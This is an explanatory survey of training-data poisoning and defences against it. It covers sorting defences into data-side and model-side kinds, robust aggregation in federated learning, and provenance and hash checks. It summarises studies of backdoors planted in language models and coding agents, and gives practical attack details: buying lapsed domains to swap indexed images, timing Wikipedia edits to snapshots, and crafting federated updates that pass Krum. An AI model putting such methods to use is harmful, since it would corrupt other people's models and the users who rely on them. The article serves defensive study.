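# Defences against training-data poisoning: protecting the data, protecting neural models and protecting non-neural models

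## How training data is poisoned and where a defender can step in

In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds, alters or relabels the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the model misbehaves either generally or only on inputs the attacker chooses. Poisoning changes the model itself, so every copy carries the fault, whereas an attack on a finished model, such as a doctored photograph that fools a face-recognition system, leaves the model unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and later ones targeted image classifiers, malware detectors and language models.

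A defender can control or clean the data, change how the model learns, or repair the model after training. The options depend on how the poison gets in and what the defender can access.

### What one bad example does to a model

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. In supervised learning, the most common case, each training example pairs an input x with a label y, the answer the model should give. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is on one example. Training is the search for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

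θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σ loss(model_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Every example enters that sum with the same weight, whoever supplied it.

A very simple spam filter counts the suspicious words in each message and stores the average count for each class. The average is itself the result of minimising a loss, since no other number has a smaller mean squared distance to the examples. Four legitimate training messages have counts of 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average 2. Four spam messages have counts of 7, 8, 8 and 9, which average 8. The filter assigns a new message to the class with the nearer average, so the dividing line is at 5. If an attacker adds a ninth training message with a count of 27 and the label "legitimate", the legitimate average rises from 2 to 7, the line moves to 7.5, and the spam message with 7 suspicious words gets through.

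The poison fraction, ε, is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. Here it is one ninth, or 11%. Adding a point at distance d from the average of n points moves that average by d/(n + 1). With 10,000 legitimate messages instead of four, the same poisoned message would shift the average by only 0.0025. A large training set therefore makes poison harmless to a plain average, as long as the attacker cannot send ever more extreme values, but it does not protect language models against some attacks.

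The spam filter is a non-neural model. Like a linear regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule, it uses features that its designer supplies. A neural model is a network of layers that learns its own features from the training data. A large one can memorise poisoned examples with little loss of accuracy on clean ones, as Zhao, Zhu and colleagues note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

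### What attackers want and what they change

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, uses the example of a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In an availability attack, also called indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to fail in general. The poisoned examples shift the boundary between the two classes until the classifier labels many ordinary stop signs as speed-limit signs. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants it to fail only on a few chosen inputs, such as the stop sign at one particular junction.

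A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, the attacker might put a small yellow sticker on some training photographs of stop signs and label them "speed limit". The trained classifier then reads clean stop signs correctly but mistakes those with the sticker for speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues built the first backdoor of this kind in 2017 by adding a small patch to training images. The attacker normally has to act twice, first to plant the association during training and later to include the trigger in the trained model's input.

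The attacker's aim affects how a defender can detect the attack. Routine accuracy tests reveal an availability attack but not a good backdoor, because the test inputs lack the backdoor's trigger.

Attackers also differ in which parts of the training data they can change. In label flipping, they change only the labels, for example by relabelling a photograph of a stop sign as "speed limit". This is easy to do, but random flips do far less damage than well-chosen ones. Finding the best set of flips is computationally intractable, so attackers approximate it. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples carry labels that look correct to a human. An attacker might submit a correctly labelled photograph of a speed-limit sign with pixel changes too faint to notice. These changes bring the network's representation of the photograph (the vector of internal activations it computes) close to its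 representation of one target stop sign. After training, the network tends to classify the target as a speed-limit sign. Clean-label attacks suit settings where someone else assigns the labels, such as malware classification, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus engines label it.

The stronger attacks treat the choice of poison as an optimisation problem with the victim's training nested inside it. The attacker looks for the alteration δ that makes the model's loss on clean validation data as large as possible, given that the victim will pick the parameters that minimise loss on the clean and poisoned examples together:

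maximise over δ: loss on validation data at θ*(δ), where θ*(δ) = argmin over θ of the loss on clean data + poison(δ)

Such attacks take a lot of computation because the attacker must work out how each candidate δ would affect the trained model. They can also require knowledge of the victim's model and data.

### From collection to use

Training data comes from the web, from users or from contractors. People and software filter and label it, and a training run uses it to set the model's parameters. The finished model is tested and deployed. Many systems then keep learning from what users send them.

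The best-documented real attacks exploited models' continued training on new data. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. It picked up offensive statements from users, and Microsoft took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious mail would pass. On VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files, someone caused a ransomware family to be misclassified by submitting similar but not identical samples of it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in all these incidents the attackers began after the model's release and relied on its makers to keep updating it.

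Poison Fountain, a more recent campaign that started in January 2026, targets data collection from the web. It asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a stream of computer code poisoned with logic errors and other bugs. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, an insider said that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. It was then unclear how many sites would join, or whether developers could easily filter out the poisoned code.

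Getting text into a training set is harder than putting it on a web page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, then ran the pages through the steps that turn a web page into training text. The poisoned comment survived text extraction in 71.9% of cases, and filters for format, language and quality then passed 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one attempt in 750. Programmatic advertisements also let outsiders put text on a page, but this route failed completely because the extracted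 text does not include their content.

The filters came from Dolma 3, an open training corpus. A commercial developer may well filter more strictly, but 0.13% of documents is still about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

### How much poison an attack needs

Whether odds of one in 750 protect anyone depends on how many poisoned documents an attack needs. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training set, which for a large language model would mean an unrealistic amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models process), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents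 mixed in at random positions. They repeated each configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

The attack trained models to produce gibberish when they encountered a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 already indicated noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents had much the same effect on the largest and smallest models, although they made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, more than twenty times the share.

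The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in their other experiments. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model on a smaller data set), made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. A possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution by clean data.

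At the odds Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 250 documents through would take about 190,000 attempted comments, which automated posting could achieve. But 250 surviving comments would carry only a small part of the poison in Souly and colleagues' documents, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

The figure of 250 documents also comes from an attack that planted a crude behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder one in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they then trained as agents that issue commands to a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. None of five runs with 250 poisoned documents produced an agent that did so. The attack worked when they poisoned roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of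 a 100-billion-token corpus. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The file path is the more worrying trigger because it can occur on the victim's own machine.

Between those amounts the results were erratic. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% in the larger one, which was trained on a bigger corpus. Each figure comes from a single run. The results may differ from those of the gibberish attack because the command is harder to teach, or because Hu and colleagues measured its effect after several rounds of clean training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of those rounds.

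It is also unsettled whether larger models are easier to poison. The agents' success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at the smallest model size to 92.7% at the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor. After clean instruction training, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the induced bias, while a 709-million-parameter model kept under 15%.

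### What a defender has to work with

Cinà and colleagues name four things that a defender may or may not have:

- The training data, poison included. With it, a defender can look for suspect examples and remove them.
- A trusted clean set, a small body of data known to be free of poison, which gives a standard of comparison.
- Control of training, which allows a different loss function or learning algorithm.
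- The parameters of the finished model, which a defender needs in order to look inside it or repair it.

Few defenders have all four. The table lists the usual situations, including that of a customer who can only query someone else's model.

| Defender's situation | Training data | Trusted clean set | Control of training | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains from scratch on collected data | Yes | Only if it builds one | Yes | Yes |
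| Fine-tunes a downloaded model | Fine-tuning data only | Only if it builds one | Fine-tuning only | Yes |
| Hands its data to an outside trainer and receives the model | Its own copy, which the trainer may have tampered with before use | Only if it holds back sound data | No | Yes |
| Queries a model through an online service | No | Only if it builds one | No | No |

A defender in the last row can still screen the inputs it sends and check the outputs it gets back.

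Even a developer with clean data and full control of training cannot count on removing a backdoor through further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on clean data in three further stages. In the largest agent, the backdoor with the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

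## Sorting defences by what they protect

*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) sorts defences by whether they protect the data or the model. It then divides the models into neural networks and all others.

Protecting the data produces a cleaner training set that any learner can use. Protecting the model means changing how it learns or repairing it afterwards, and these methods depend on the type of model. Training a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, is a mathematical problem with a single best answer. A defender can change that problem and work out the effect. This is rarely possible with a neural network, but a defender can examine its internal activations for signs of a backdoor.

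Ramirez and colleagues state this classification in one sentence but group their examples under collaborative learning, federated learning and miscellaneous methods. The table sorts seven of the miscellaneous methods by what they protect.

| Defence | What the defender does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Label sanitisation | Gives each training example the commonest label among its nearest neighbours | Data |
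| De-Pois | Trains a stand-in for a clean model and rejects examples that it scores as suspicious | Data |
| KUAFUDET | Keeps suspicious files that a malware detector passed as harmless out of later training | Data |
| K-LID-SVM | Gives likely outliers less weight when fitting a support vector machine | Model, non-neural |
| Kernel-based SVM | Rewrites a support vector machine's training objective to allow for wrong labels | Model, non-neural |
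| ANTIDOTE | Fits an anomaly detector with a statistic that resists outliers | Model, non-neural |
| Bagging | Trains several classifiers on different samples of the data and combines their predictions | Model, either kind |

It is debatable whether ANTIDOTE, a defence for systems that detect anomalies in network traffic, protects the data or the model. Ramirez and colleagues describe it as discarding outliers, which would make it a data-side defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe it more specifically, as a change to the learning method and not the data. The detector learns the directions in which traffic varies most, and ANTIDOTE measures that variation by the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values barely affect, instead of the variance.

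K-LID-SVM is also a borderline case. It scores every example for signs of poisoning, much as a filter would, but keeps them all and gives the suspicious ones less weight. A weight of zero would have the same effect as deletion, but weighting, unlike deletion, works only with learners that accept weights.

None of the seven methods is specific to neural networks, so the class for protecting neural models is empty. Other surveys include many methods that could fit there. For example, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes pruning, in which a defender deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may depend on them.

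### Other ways to divide the defences

Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences into six families by what the defender does and when. Goldblum and colleagues group defences by their result, which may be a warning, a repaired model or a model the poison never affected. Vassilev and colleagues list countermeasures separately for each type of attack.

Several surveys sort defences by the stage at which the defender acts. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defences before, during and after training. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) uses the same three stages and ties the first to the data, the second to the algorithm and the third to the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) uses two stages, training and inference, which is the use of the finished model.

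| Scheme | Classes | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramirez and colleagues | Data; neural models; non-neural models | What the defender changes and which learners the method suits | When the defence runs and which attacks it addresses |
| Cinà and colleagues | Training data sanitisation; robust training; model inspection; model sanitisation; trigger reconstruction; test data sanitisation | The defender's task at each point | Whether a method suits non-neural models |
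| Goldblum and colleagues | Detection; repair; prevention during training | Whether the defender ends up with a warning or a usable model | Whether detection examines the data or the model |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Availability; targeted; backdoor; model poisoning | Which attacks lack good countermeasures | How far one method serves against several attacks |
| Li and colleagues | Before, during and after training | When to act and what access that takes | The difference between repairing a model and screening its inputs |
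| Hershkovitz | Data before training; algorithm during it; model afterwards | How the stage relates to the object | Which learners a method suits |
| Wang and Luan | Training; inference | What a defender can still do after deployment | Whether a training-time method changes the data or the learner |

Sorting defences by attack reveals gaps that sorting them into data and model defences hides. When Cinà and colleagues matched defences to the attacks on which researchers had tested them, they found about fifty for backdoors whose trigger is a small patch, but only eleven for triggers that blend into the scene, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. They found none for availability attacks that optimise the poison while leaving the labels correct. These 2022 counts show how unevenly researchers had spread their effort by then. However, sorting by attack means listing some defences more than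 once. Data sanitisation, for example, appears under three of the four attack types that Vassilev and colleagues discuss.

Even surveys with similar categories classify some methods differently. A defence called RONI leaves out any training example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as data sanitisation, while Cinà and colleagues classify it as robust training. Activation clustering groups training examples by their representations to look for a separate cluster of poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as data sanitisation too, but Cinà and colleagues classify it as model inspection.

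Sorting defences by stage also leaves some hard to place. Wang and Luan list spectral signatures, a way of finding outlying representations, among inference-time defences, but the other two surveys treat it as a way to clean training data. Wang and Luan list neural attention distillation as a training-time defence, whereas Cinà and colleagues call it model sanitisation. The method repairs a network that already has a backdoor by retraining it under the guidance of a fine-tuned "teacher" network. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that some defences belong to several families, and they placed those where the text flowed best.

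### How to place a defence

Classifying defences by what the defender changes, rather than what the defender examines, resolves most of these disagreements. A data-side defence changes the training set or controls what enters it, so anyone who trains on the resulting set in the ordinary way still gets the protection. A model-side defence changes the learning algorithm, the trained parameters or the way the system combines predictions, so the protection is lost if someone else trains on the same data in the ordinary way.

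RONI is a data-side defence because the defender keeps only a shorter list of examples and discards any models trained to produce it, though there may be many. Activation clustering can be either kind of defence, depending on what the defender does after detecting a suspicious cluster. Deleting the cluster and retraining cleans the data, while using it as evidence that a network needs repair is a step towards a model-side defence.

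The second part of the test is how much access the defender needs to the data, the training process and the finished model. A defence's class only roughly indicates this. According to Cinà and colleagues, robust training requires control of the training process, but cleaning the training data does not. Within their other families, methods differ widely in the access they need.

Defences that protect the same thing can have different requirements, as two methods for reconstructing a backdoor's trigger from a trained network show. Both search for a small change that pushes many inputs into the same class. Goldblum and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse needs clean images and the network's parameters. DeepInspect needs no clean images because it first uses the network to generate a substitute for its training data. Of the two, a defender without a trusted clean set could use only DeepInspect.

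### Hard cases

Many filters for training data need a trained network, which the defender obtains by training one on the suspect data or getting one from elsewhere. Two photographs of the same stop sign may differ at almost every pixel, so comparing raw images reveals little, and the defender compares the network's representations of them instead. These filters still count as defences that protect the data, because they produce a cleaner training set.

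In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) used ImageBind, a pretrained network, to turn images into vectors, then trained ordinary classifiers on those vectors to tell poisoned images from clean ones. They trained four types of classifier, each on five different shares of the data, from 10% to 50%. They tested the resulting twenty detectors on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack, and support vector machines performed best.

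This filter combines a neural network, ImageBind, with a non-neural classifier to protect the large vision network that will train on the filtered data. Only the protected model determines the category, so the filter is a data-side defence for a neural model. The defender needs a copy of ImageBind that is free of backdoors and examples of poison to train the classifier. The defender can add detectors for new attacks, but this helps only once the attacks are known.

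Voting ensembles raise a different problem because they don't fit the division into neural and non-neural models. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so one poisoned example can affect only one voter. The defence is model-side because it removes no training examples and relies on how the system combines predictions, but the voters can be decision trees as easily as neural networks. Such methods need a further class for defences that work with any learner, which would also include bagging.

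The same ensemble can also filter the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early defence for detectors of unusual network traffic in which models trained on different parts of the data voted on which examples to keep. This method is data-side because the vote produces a cleaner training set, whereas an ensemble that votes on the final prediction is model-side.

Data augmentation alters training examples, but it is usually a model-side defence that requires control of training. With a technique called mixup, for instance, the training program blends pairs of images and their labels, which can disrupt a trigger or the faint pixel changes of a clean-label attack. Wang and Luan call this regularisation at the level of the data. The program creates new blends on each pass and usually leaves the stored training set unchanged, poison included, so anyone who trained on that set without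 mixup would lose the protection. If the defender instead saved a blended copy and trained only on that, mixup would be a data-side defence.

A linear classifier on top of a frozen neural network is both a neural and a non-neural model. Many developers download a network, keep its parameters fixed and train only a simple classifier on its representations. Poison in their own training data can move the classifier's boundary but cannot change the representations, so defences for non-neural linear models apply. Poison in the network's original training data, however, affects a neural learner, and a more robust linear classifier will not remove a backdoor from the network's representations.

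The classification should therefore depend on which part of the model learns from the suspect data. A frozen network also helps some attackers, because they can calculate in advance how it will represent their poison. Clean-label attacks that imitate a target's representation rely on this calculation. Cinà and colleagues report that such attacks fail completely when the victim updates the whole network.

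The classification does not cover filters that act when someone uses the model. One of them, STRIP, overlays other images on each incoming image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The overlays soon make an ordinary stop sign hard to recognise, which tends to change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same whatever the overlay, a small trigger is probably determining it. STRIP changes neither the training data nor the model, so it needs a separate class for input defences.

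Ramirez and colleagues found no defences against poisoning that operate at test time, although one such defence, STRIP, dates from 2019. Cinà and colleagues list about ten and class them as data cleaning. That makes sense if "data" includes inputs, but it obscures an important difference in access. A customer who can only query a model can filter its inputs but can't do any other kind of cleaning. Input filters can check for triggers and perhaps for the effects of targeted attacks, but they cannot undo an availability attack, which makes the model get ordinary inputs wrong.

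### Federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends each client the current model. The client trains it on local data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

This arrangement fits the classification badly because the server never sees the training data and so cannot clean it. Clients can clean their own examples, but a malicious client will not. It can also attack without poisoning any examples, by sending whatever numbers it likes as its update, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. It can multiply that update by a large factor to outweigh everyone else's in the average.

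The server can respond with robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of unusual updates. By the test above, this is a model-side defence because it changes the learning algorithm, but it resembles outlier removal applied to updates instead of training examples. It also works on lists of numbers from any kind of model, so its methods cannot be sorted into neural and non-neural classes either.

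Suppose five clients send updates for a single parameter. Four are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The fifth is malicious and sends −6. The plain average is then −0.32, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values, here 1.5 and −6, and averages the other three, which gives 0.97. The median, 1.0, is also close to the honest average. For a full update, the server applies either rule to each parameter separately.

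Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, selects one client's entire update. With n clients, of which the server assumes that at most f are malicious, it gives each update u a score:

score(uᵢ) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to uᵢ

The server applies the update with the lowest score. With five clients and f = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The update of 1.0 scores (1.1 − 1.0)² + (1.0 − 0.8)² = 0.05. The other honest updates score between 0.10 and 0.41, and the update of −6 scores about 95, so Krum selects 1.0.

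The known weakness of these rules is that they treat unusual updates as malicious. Suppose the fifth client is honest but sends 6 because its user writes in a different language from the others. The average of all five updates is now 2.08, but the trimmed mean is only 1.2 because it discards the 6, so the shared model would learn little from that user. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that median-based and similar rules work well when all clients draw their data from the same distribution, but less well in federated learning, where clients' data often come from different distributions.

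An attacker can exploit the same weakness by sending an update that looks ordinary. If the malicious client in the first example sends 0.88, its Krum score is 0.021 and the update of 1.0 now scores 0.024, so Krum selects the attacker's update. A shift from 1.0 to 0.88 does little harm to one parameter, but a neural network may have millions, and an attacker whose update is selected determines the change to all of them in that round. Small shifts can add up across parameters and rounds. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get past robust aggregation by designing their updates to satisfy its checks.

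Krum favours updates that resemble each other, so several attackers who coordinate can make their own updates look typical. Another rule, FoolsGold, instead gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually similar, on the assumption that honest clients with different data should produce different updates. It could therefore penalise honest clients that hold similar data. Which rule is safer depends on how varied the honest clients' data is, and the server cannot see that data.

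Secure aggregation, a privacy measure, hides even the individual updates from the server. Clients mask their updates with cryptography so that the server learns only the combined result. This protects users, since an update can reveal information about the data behind it, but it also prevents the server from screening updates one by one. The server can still have the combined model checked. In BaFFLe, it sends the new model to randomly chosen clients, who test it on their own data and compare its error rates on each class with those of earlier models. If enough clients report a suspicious change, the server rejects the whole round, including the honest updates.

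## Controlling where training data comes from

A defender that holds its own training data can protect it before checking whether any example looks suspicious. Access control limits who can change the data. Hashes reveal whether a file has changed, digital signatures show who approved it, and provenance records show where the data came from and how it was handled afterwards. None of these measures depends on what the examples contain, so they work equally well for text, images and sensor readings.

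Access control matters because an attacker who can edit the stored training set does not need to trick a web crawler. The policy researcher Banerjee points out that such an attacker can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends a database in which people can add entries but cannot change or delete existing ones. Whoever revises an example stores the new version as a separate entry and signs it. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, stops the run and audits the data. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposed similar cryptographic protection for the software and the trained model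 as well as the data.

### What a hash check proves

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, while a photograph with one altered pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that has the same hash as a given file. For a dataset of captioned photographs, the check works as follows:

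1. When the curator collects a photograph, they compute its hash and publish it beside the photograph's web address and caption.
2. A user later downloads whatever is at that address and computes the hash of the file received.
3. If the two hashes match, the user keeps the photograph. Otherwise the user discards it.

A match proves that the user has exactly the file the curator hashed. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a stop sign for a doctored one after step 1, the hashes differ and the doctored version never reaches the training set. But if the attacker doctored the photograph before the curator collected it, the hashes still match. The check also can't detect an incorrect caption.

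An attacker who can rewrite the published list could replace the hashes along with the photographs. To prevent this, the curator signs the list with a private key, and users verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact list.

Hashes help only if someone checks the downloaded data against them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two collections of celebrity photographs, came with hashes, but most of the popular scripts for downloading them didn't check them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports a similar failure in four major coding agents, which used a hash to request a particular reviewed version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it.

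### Images that change after a dataset is indexed

Many image datasets are too large to distribute as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems, so their curators publish only an index of web addresses and captions. Each user then downloads the images from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can change the image at an indexed address after the dataset is built, so that users receive something the curator never saw. The paper calls this split-view poisoning. Curators' automatic checks do not prevent it, because they run while the dataset is being built. LAION's curators, for example, used a neural network at that stage to discard images that did not fit their captions, as Gupta and Passerone describe.

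The simplest way to take over an address is to buy its domain name after the owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues looked for such domains in ten datasets and ranked them by cost per image. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of COYO-700M. For $1,000, the share ranged from roughly 0.01% in some of the largest datasets to 0.61% in FaceScrub. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection. Curators therefore need to compute hashes when they collect the images, not when they publish the index.

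To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker in this scenario cannot change the captions, so the researchers chose 1,000 images whose existing captions suited their purpose, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M. They replaced these images in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the target image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second experiment, also with 1,000 images, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack on the two datasets they checked. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

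After the researchers contacted the curators, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards many clean images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Most of these were probably harmless, because websites routinely resize, crop and re-encode their pictures.

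A perceptual hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly, so checking it would avoid rejecting many images with minor changes. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues concluded that this check would offer little protection.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Developers train models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker can exploit this by editing a page just before it is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

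The attacker needs to know when the program will reach a given article. For the English Wikipedia, it started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Its start time was public, and the edit history showed roughly when it had copied each article the previous time. The prediction is then simple:

expected copying time = start of this snapshot + (previous copying time − start of previous snapshot)

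If the program copied an article 9 hours after the previous snapshot started, the attacker should expect it to copy the article about 9 hours after the next one starts. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, but the previous copying time was itself uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average. The attacker has to edit the article before the program copies it, but an edit made too early may be reverted first. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. Across 35 other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Of these, 22 were easier to poison than English, mainly because snapshots of smaller encyclopedias take less time and are more predictable.

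The 6.5% is useful mainly as the chance that one malicious edit succeeds, about one in 15. An attacker interested in a few articles can improve those odds by trying again. The figure is often quoted as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but poisoning that much would require editing every article, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before then.

Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying were spread over 24 hours, a bad edit would be live when its article was copied only about 10% of the time. The second is to hold the snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes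 would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Both remedies are weaker if the attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts, picks articles that few people watch, or makes changes that look correct to a human reader.

General web crawls such as Common Crawl lack even these protections, since they have no earlier approved version to compare with and no editors to undo bad changes. The NSA and its partners suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, an idea they take from Carlini and colleagues. This makes poisoning harder, though someone who already posts automated comments across thousands of sites could still manage it. The agencies advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data properly not to use it until better safeguards exist.

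Vetting has to be thorough because very little poison can be enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest agent still sometimes ran the attacker's command when only 0.0005% of its pretraining data was poisoned. For comparison, $60 would have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is twenty times that share, although the LAION-400M figure is for images and the other is for text.

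### Verified origin, harmful content

The main limit of all these measures is that data can come from the right source and still be poisoned. In June 2026, attackers hijacked the publishing credentials for a family of Red Hat software packages and released 32 malicious packages under its name. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the packages carried integrity signatures, so checking for signatures would not have warned users. This attack involved software, but an attacker with a stolen key could sign a poisoned dataset in the same way.

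Poison can also come from the legitimate owner of an account. Developers often download checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) and datasets for post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant or agent. In *Trained to betray*, a November report from Microsoft, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to execute an attacker's code. A hash would confirm that the download arrived intact, but it would not reveal poison that was already in the file. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* adds that developers often treat datasets and pretrained parameters as black boxes.

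The NSA and its partners recommend asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This makes the supplier answerable for careless sourcing, but a supplier can rule out only the poisoned data it knows about. Content credentials are signed metadata that record who made a picture and how they edited it. The agencies caution that these credentials cannot establish whether the content is true. A developer who needs more assurance has to examine the data or inspect the downloaded model.

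### Using origin to find poison

Records of origin can help with that examination if the defender uses them to group examples instead of to vouch for them. An attacker who compromises a few sensors or accounts will usually poison much of what they send, so suspect examples tend to share a source. In 2017 Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned this into a filter:

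1. Divide the untrusted examples into groups by source, such as the device or account that sent them.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted examples and another on all except one group.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on a trusted clean set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, remove the group permanently.
5. Repeat for each remaining group.

Testing examples in groups by source makes harmful data easier to detect than testing each example separately, as RONI does. One example may barely change the model, but fifty from the same compromised device have a more visible effect on its accuracy. Grouping also saves computation, because the defender trains models for each source instead of each example.

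Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on support vector machines. Each simulated device sent either only clean data or only poisoned data. In one attack, the poisoned examples had flipped labels, and their features were shifted towards the other class. The table gives the average accuracy when each device contributed 50 examples. Guessing between the two classes would give an accuracy of about 50%.

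| Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Filtering by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
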